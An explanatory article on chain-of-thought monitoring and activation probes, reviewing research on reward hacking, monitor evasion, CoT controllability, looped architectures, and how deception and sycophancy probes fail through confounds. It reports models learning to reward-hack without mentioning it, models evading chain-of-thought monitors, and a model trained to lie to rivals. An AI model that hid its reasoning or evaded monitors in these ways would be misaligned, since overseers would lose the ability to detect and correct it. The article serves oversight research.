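A developer who finds "Let's hack" in a chain of thought may want to penalise the model for writing it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that their monitor caught more reward hacking when it could read the model's reasoning. When they trained a model against such a monitor, they found that the penalty can lead the model to keep hacking without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

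A simple reward for the coding agent shows why. Let $P$ be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward is

$$R = P - \lambda M$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that the task has no honest solution. An agent that tries honestly and fails gets 0. One that cheats and writes about it gets $1 - \lambda$. One that cheats without writing about it gets 1, the highest reward available, however large the penalty is. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more, so if the agent ever cheats silently, training will favour doing so again. The developer sees fewer flags and can't tell from the chain of thought whether there is also less cheating.

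A reward on the text need not make it harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies pairs of rewards, one for the text and one for the final output, by how they interact. In a favourable pair, writing text that scores well also leads the model to compute the right answer, so both rewards strengthen useful reasoning. The rewards above form an unfavourable pair, because the agent is rewarded for cheating but penalised for writing about it. The framework correctly predicted the effect on monitorability in two tasks, one involving hidden backdoors in code and the other tracking a series of coin flips. Both are much simpler than training a commercial model.

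Training can also make a chain of thought more useful to a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The reward requires no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so there is no flag that the model could learn to avoid.

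The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had made less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method still seems better suited to revealing what a model is about to do than why, because a chain of thought can predict an output very well without giving its cause. A reader can tell from a fluent argument for option B that the answer will be B, but the argument may not mention the professor.

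### OpenAI's accidental grading

Many developers try not to train on the chain of thought at all. In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had done so by accident, after it built a system to detect this kind of training and ran it on past work. During reinforcement learning, language models called graders score a record of what the model did, and the score feeds into the reward. For several models, some graders could also read the chain of thought. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini among the affected models, but not GPT-5.5. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* also includes GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

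OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability and gave two main reasons for thinking the damage was small. Letting the graders see the reasoning didn't measurably change the scores they gave, and scores on OpenAI's monitorability suite stayed fairly constant over the relevant stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on the score.

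Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, but there might still be an effect too rare for these measurements to detect. For instance, suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the runs the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked those runs down. Over a long period of training, the model could learn not to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

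The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, and the penalty would have applied to 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million runs overall. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Whether so few runs could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which the company keeps secret. Redwood thinks the total may be so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure makes that argument a little weaker.

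OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain properties of the chain of thought, such as sounding more confident. All but one involved more graded samples than any of the released models had, and those amounts of training did not change the properties. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested. It also asked for experiments on training a model out of rare remarks about its goals, which may be much easier than changing how confident it sounds throughout.

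The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such remarks at about 3%. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model carried it out. OpenAI's evidence about the model's goals would suffer more, because researchers might wrongly conclude that a model had no worrying goals once it stopped mentioning them.

Redwood warned that a chain of thought could become less informative even if the developer keeps a promise never to grade it. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. Training that rewards only the final answer can also change the reasoning, because a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may avoid it there too. Redwood considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

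### Can a model shape its reasoning on request?

Nothing in the hint experiments suggests that the models hid anything deliberately. To do so, a model would also have to be able to control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability, and in March 2026 it released a test of it, CoT-Control. The test has over 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

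The 13 models that OpenAI tested were bad at following instructions about their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. The ranges may differ because OpenAI's covers only current frontier models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was older. The same models followed such instructions 38% to 69% of the time when they applied to the final output, so the models generally understood what to do.

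The models' mistakes also suggest a lack of control. The Decoder describes a case in which GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used the word four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI also used automated search to find prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

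Larger open models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought than smaller ones. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced this control. The control score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI took this as good news, since developers were making models reason for longer and giving them more reinforcement learning, but acknowledged that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

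The test is only a proxy for the ability to hide something, because a model could be good at avoiding a word on request but bad at leaving out a motive without being asked, or the reverse. A low score is still reassuring, because a model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to keep out every sign of a long plan. The score is much less informative about the everyday biases that Duzan and Cooper Stickland studied, because a model doesn't need control over its reasoning to leave out something it never had to write down.

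### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI released a model with far more control over its chain of thought. In chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, which takes the figures from OpenAI's system card. Comparing chains of similar length is important because a model that wrote less would otherwise seem to have gained control. For the same reason, these figures can't be compared with the 0.3% that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI measured at a length of 10,000 characters.

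Astra's system card, as The Stack quotes it, also describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Full-context monitors see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so access to the actions did not prevent the drop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden encoding, in which a model hides its reasoning in text that seems to be about something else.

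OpenAI infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning on a hard task, which would require no hidden encoding.

The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This could be because Astra misbehaves less or because it shows less of its misbehaviour. The drop in monitorability makes it harder to tell which, to the extent that the flags depended on the models' written reasoning.

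### Was the architecture responsible?

Shortly before the release, reports emerged that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends each token's activations through some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. This lets a model do more with the same number of parameters, and Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a way to save computing power. Safety researchers were alarmed because the computation in the extra passes does not appear in the text.

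How much this matters depends on the number of passes. For the bound on opaque serial depth, running the same ten layers three times counts roughly as 30 layers. A few repetitions are therefore comparable to making the model somewhat deeper, which developers have done for years. They would not give Astra the unlimited hidden reasoning of a recurrent network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this point by comparing the depth of the company's frontier models with GPT-4's.

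Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was less concerned about Astra's depth than about what would come next. Once a company has a looped model that works, it can improve performance by adding passes, until the model does almost all its reasoning in its activations. Greenblatt had relied heavily on chains of thought when he helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and he thought such a model would have greatly undermined that work. Pachocki replied that he wanted to avoid "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026) observed that people on both sides of this exchange had co-written the July 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability.

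The two men could both be right, since one was talking about Astra's present depth and the other about where the technique leads. They disagree more on what caused the decline that OpenAI measured. Pachocki said that the trend did not depend on changes in architecture, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026) he gives three other reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between text that they train and text that they leave alone. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, lets them do more without writing anything down.

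Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also rejects the idea that looping is to blame. He argues that a more capable model writes fewer intermediate steps because it makes fewer mistakes and retraces its steps less often. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This explains shorter chains of thought well, but it explains less about why Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's at most lengths. A stronger model may do more per written token, which would itself mean that its chain of thought leaves more out.

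No public evidence separates these causes. The cleanest test would be to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether they loop, and compare their monitorability. Outsiders can't do this, so they can't check OpenAI's claim that looping has a small effect until OpenAI publishes such a comparison.

### What OpenAI found in November

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, is a broader study of the causes, covering pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated training data. The researchers measured two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability (how well a model performs without written reasoning) and CoT controllability. These correspond roughly to necessity and propensity. A model with higher no-CoT capability has less need to write its reasoning down, and as controllability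 rises, a monitor has less reason to trust that the model will write down what it doesn't need to.

OpenAI found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved what models can do without a chain of thought. The finding on architecture qualifies the company's earlier position, because it suggests that architecture can matter even if Astra's particular design had only a small effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

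The result on reinforcement learning is surprising, because OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability. The March result came from a small open model learning mathematics. Reinforcement learning for a frontier model covers many more kinds of task, some of which may reward following detailed instructions. This might explain why the results differ, but it is a guess. The March result was a poor guide to Astra's behaviour, and one of the main reasons for optimism no longer holds.

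OpenAI says both proxies have limits. No-CoT capability shows what a model could leave out of its chain of thought, but a monitor's success depends on what the model actually leaves out. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and that, in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Controllability is therefore best treated as a warning sign. A high score is a reason for a developer to test monitoring directly, but it can't replace that test.

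The finding on pretraining is the hardest for developers to act on, because better pretraining is one of their main ways of improving models. OpenAI measures pretraining quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) gives the company's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model that has produced new results in mathematics. If capability without a chain of thought keeps rising as this loss falls, each generation of models would need to write down less, even if the developer avoided looping and never graded a chain of thought.

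Pachocki expects methods for checking alignment to get worse. He has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not exceed them until they reach a specific monitoring goal, such as a successor to the CoT monitor. OpenAI has released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

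## How does a linear probe work, and what does a good score prove?

A linear probe can recover information that a model's activations carry but its chain of thought leaves out. Training a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples and a standard statistical fit, and the score is often close to perfect, but finding out what the probe has learned to recognise is much harder.

### Choosing examples, a layer and tokens

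If the coding agent's cheating runs all come from hard tasks and its honest ones from easy tasks, a probe trained on these runs can separate them by difficulty alone. Researchers therefore prefer matched pairs, which differ in the target property and in as little else as possible.

For their deception probes, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements and placed each one after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and, separately, after one describing a deceptive assistant. They cut off the last five words, so that the statement could still end truthfully or falsely, and used only the activations at the remaining words. Those words are identical in both versions, but their activations differ because attention brings in information from the system prompt. If the researchers had included the system prompt's tokens, the probe could have just detected the words "honest" and "deceptive".

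The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. In the data for the sycophancy probes, a professor states a belief and the assistant either agrees with a false claim or says what is true. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the assistant agrees. Without these examples, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting agreement alone. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check whether their probes still relied on agreement.

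To choose a layer, researchers usually train a probe at every layer and compare the results by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The best of 32 layers will score highest partly by luck, so researchers have to compute the final score on data they didn't use to choose the layer. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, chooses the layer using only the training data.

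A reply usually has many tokens, and the probe has to combine their activations into one score. This is called pooling. Last-token pooling uses only the final token, and mean pooling averages over all of them. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{score} = \sum_s \alpha_s \,(v \cdot h_s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_s}}{\sum_r e^{q \cdot h_r}}$$

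Here $h_s$ is the activation at token $s$. Training fits two vectors: $v$, which is used to score each token, and $q$, which determines the token's weight $\alpha_s$. The weights add up to 1. The probe is no longer strictly linear, because the weights depend on the activations.

The best way to pool token scores depends on where the evidence is. In the sycophancy data, the assistant says that Bishkek is in either Germany or Kyrgyzstan, so the two versions differ only at the end. Suppose that the last of 12 tokens scores 3 points higher in the sycophantic version and the others don't differ on average. Last-token pooling keeps the whole gap, while mean pooling shrinks it to 0.25 points, which is harder to distinguish from the random variation of the other 11 scores. Last-token probes did best on this task and worst at recognising high-stakes situations, where the evidence can be anywhere in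 the conversation.

### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, turns an activation $h$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so with fewer training examples than that, some choice of weights will almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on examples that were not used to fit it.

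The difference of means needs no such fitting. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones,

$$\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and the score of a new activation is $\delta \cdot h$.

An example with two numbers per activation shows how the methods differ. Suppose honest runs average (0, 0) and cheating runs average (1, 1). Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The groups differ by the same amount in both numbers, but the second number is noisier.

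The difference of means is (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the two numbers. Cheating runs score 2 points higher on average, and the variance within each group is 1 + 4 = 5. The gap between a random cheating run and a random honest one has mean 2 and variance 10, and the AUROC is the chance that it is positive. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{10}}\right) \approx 0.74$$

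A better classifier gives the noisy number less weight. Dividing each number's difference by its variance gives the best linear direction, (1, 0.25). The average gap is now 1.25 and the variance within each group is 1 + 0.25² × 4 = 1.25, so the AUROC is $\Phi(1.25/\sqrt{2.5}) \approx 0.79$. Using the first number alone would give 0.76, so the noisy number does help, but only if its weight is small.

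The two methods also give different results for individual runs. The difference of means gives the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same score. If half of all runs involve cheating, the best classifier puts the probability of cheating at 80% for the first and 47% for the second.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves the general result that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix records how the numbers vary and how they vary together. The direction is the right one for sorting runs, but it can misrepresent how the groups differ. In the example, someone reading the classifier's weights could conclude that cheating shows up mainly in the first number, although it shifts both equally.

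The best direction may also stop being the best if the noise changes. If the two variances were swapped in a new codebase, the classifier's AUROC would fall to 0.67, while the difference of means would still reach 0.74. Marks and Tegmark therefore corrected for the covariance only when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data. On other datasets, the uncorrected difference of means did about as well as logistic regression in their two larger models, but not in the smallest.

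### From a score to an alarm

To use a probe as an alarm, you need a threshold. The output of logistic regression looks like a probability, but it reflects how common cheating was in the training data, so 0.5 may be the wrong threshold in ordinary use. Suppose that half the training runs involved cheating but, as in the earlier example, only 20 in 10,000 do in ordinary use. If nothing else has changed, an output of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, corresponds to odds of 4 to 499 in ordinary use, a probability of about 0.8%. The raw score from a difference of means doesn't even have a natural midpoint to use as a threshold.

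A developer can instead run the probe on harmless traffic, choose a threshold that only 1% of that traffic exceeds, and measure recall on known bad cases. The threshold may not suit other traffic. Bajwa and Poesio reported AUROC partly because no single threshold was comparable across their training data and the new datasets.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A high score on new examples shows that a linear classifier can recover the labels from the activations. Researchers call such information linearly decodable. They usually name the probe after the labels, but it may have learned something else that correlates with them.

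In the best-known example, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. These probes were small neural networks, but linear probes can have the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on science, a topic left out of the training. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, which looked like a general ability to recognise truth.

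Then they negated some of the science statements, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They trained new probes with the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

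A score below chance suggests that the probe tracks something whose relationship to truth reverses when the sentence contains "not". One candidate is word association, since "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the sentence says that Paris is in France or that it is not. Another is the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of simple statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most probable next word after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". A probe that tracks word association or probability would do well on the simple statements and badly on the negated ones.

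Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested linear probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and one that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse became dominant, and the probes generalised well. Tests on un-negated statements alone would have given no reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 5.

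The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann saw the failure even though they used some of their model's last layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that generalising to negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Training data also matter, since Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-two" and similar sentences with "smaller", were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. The two tasks have no obvious surface feature in common, so this is fairly good evidence that the models represent something more general.

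A probe that separates true statements from false ones might still not be detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties it could have found, such as being commonly believed, or being both true and easy to verify online. Researchers need statements with undisputed labels to train a probe, and most such statements are commonly believed and easy to check. They can remove some of the overlap between truth and these other properties, but the need for undisputed labels limits how much.

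### When two labels agree on every example

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) constructs a case in which what a probe detects is completely ambiguous. The system prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value is always also the required answer. A probe for the truth and a probe for the required answer would be the same probe, because they would have the same training data.

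In conversations with rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true value, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the true value has an AUROC of $1 - a$ for the required answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. That makes it an almost perfect detector of the required answer, so the low score need not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value with an AUROC of 1.000, but they also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

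Testing on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes fitted under different system prompts each made no mistakes on held-out ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Ruling out shortcuts

One early safeguard tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn the task rather than from information in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For their control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might always be labelled a preposition. English grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so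 the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe also memorised a good deal.

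*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a good score on the control task always comes from the probe itself, since the representation may also help solve the task even though the labels are random. The paper's prompt-based method scored 74.5% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

A cruder control is to shuffle the labels of the training examples. This can expose a mistake in the procedure, such as test examples that leak into training, but it can't expose a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the confound. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which classifies texts by ten emotions, illustrates this limit. Its best probe was 63.6% accurate, 53 points above the shuffled control, which scored 10.6%, about the same as guessing. But the probe was only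 9 points above a classifier that used only the words of the text, which reached 54.6%.

A more useful control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes any other link between the activations and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. The researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which left the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

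The word-based classifier in the emotion study is a text-only baseline. Such a baseline typically counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tries word pairs, short sequences of characters and the length of the prompt, and compares the probe with whichever does best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

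Many high probe scores are less impressive when compared with those of a classifier that uses only word counts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two sets of replies from a Gemma model, and the activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. The gap can be wider on new kinds of text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than an attention probe on the evaluation datasets. Beating word counts still doesn't prove that a probe detects what it was meant to. It may be using the model's knowledge, or only features of the text that word counts miss.

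Matched pairs stop a probe from relying on differences in wording, but it may still rely on differences in context. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the probed words are identical and only the instruction to be deceptive differs. The probe might detect that instruction instead of an intention to deceive, which may partly explain why it did much worse on role-playing scenarios where the honest and deceptive answers followed the same prompt. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this directly by placing true and false answers after the same system prompt. The AUROC of one earlier probe, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

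Out-of-distribution tests are most informative when researchers design them to test a specific suspicion, as with negation. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that truth probes were detecting obedience, because models learn honesty and instruction-following together. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. A probe trained on true and false statements and their negations had an AUROC of 0.105, meaning it nearly always scored the wrong answer in the right brackets higher. Training on negations had addressed one confound but had not separated truth from obedience.

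The researchers then added training examples in which the system prompt demanded a false answer, and the new probe scored 1.000. This was expected, because they had designed the examples to separate truth from obedience. The probe also did better on the role-playing data, which suggests that the confound had been causing errors there. But passing such tests rules out only the confounds that someone thought to test for. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's confound tests but scored 0.171 when true and false role-play answers followed the same prompt.

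### Information the model may not use

A probe that detects the property it is named after may still rely on information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe can derive accurate judgements from a model's activations even if those judgements play no part in how the model produces its answer.

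In Jayabahu's experiment, the secret value appears in the prompt, so the probe with a perfect score may be reading a copy carried through the model's layers. The score shows that the value is still available at the last layer, but not that the model uses it when lying.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is missing. A single failure is much weaker evidence, as the ally-trained probe showed, because the information may be present in a form that the training examples did not pick out.

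Two equally accurate probes can find directions that differ in how much they affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression and difference-of-means probes, which were about equally accurate at classifying statements on Spanish vocabulary. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. For probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction closed 77% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed 13%.

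## How well do probes detect deception and other behaviour?

A probe can work as an alarm whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads, but it has to be accurate on conversations and tasks that weren't in its training data. Most published probes do well on data that resemble their training data and much worse on unfamiliar data, especially probes meant to detect deception.

### High-stakes conversations

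*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests whether a probe can recognise conversations in which a model's answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The researchers fitted probes to layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical records, chats with an assistant and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

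The researchers compared the probes with language models that monitored the same conversations. Some of these monitors were only prompted, while others were fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probes. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the compute. Prompted monitors with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

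At a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the monitors should be used alone to decide whether to act on a user, but that a probe could flag conversations for closer review.

Probes improve a lot with a little data from the setting where they will be used. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the same source as the test data improved the probes, and with more of them the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The fine-tuned monitors did not get this extra data and might have improved as much with it.

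The researchers also wrote prompts to find the probe's weak points. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It also gave a lower score to a question about how to harass people on the streets when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary came first. Both mistakes suggest that the probe relies partly on how dangerous or harmless the words sound overall.

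GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so the probes may have learned to reproduce its labels rather than recognise high stakes. The researchers reply that people who labelled a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with each other, and that its labels correlate with some dangerous behaviours identified independently. This is a reasonable defence for a concept with no sharp boundary. However, the researchers also discarded test conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, so the probes would probably do worse on unfiltered traffic.

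### Long prompts and real traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes for use with the public. The probes are meant to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions.

Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because mean pooling dilutes a harmful passage more as the prompt gets longer. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 500 tokens but only 0.01 in a prompt of 50,000. Attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

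Kramár and colleagues' new probe designs use the highest token score in the prompt, or the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens. In the example, the highest token score is 10 however long the prompt is. A longer prompt, however, has more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. If one harmless token in 10,000 does so, independently of the others, then about 5% of harmless 500-token prompts and over 99% of harmless 50,000-token prompts contain at least one. Averaging over neighbouring tokens makes such accidents rarer.

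The new probe designs handled long prompts despite being trained only on shorter ones. Including long prompts would have made training more than ten times as expensive. The best designs made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests. The error measure penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

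Probes needed varied training data as well as a better design to work across different kinds of traffic. Kramár and colleagues did not fully solve the problems with multi-turn conversations or with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Training or attacks aimed at a probe can weaken it, and the techniques Kramár and colleagues used did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

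### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is harder to label than a dangerous request because it depends on what the model does. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* tested for it in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they are graded. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the two versions by their activations.

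They also tested the classifiers on versions fine-tuned on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks. The average score generally rose with the percentage of reward hacks, although it levelled off in Qwen. They then compared the classifiers' verdict on each reply with GPT-4o's judgement of the text, using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged replies that really are bad). F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 for all versions trained on some reward hacks.

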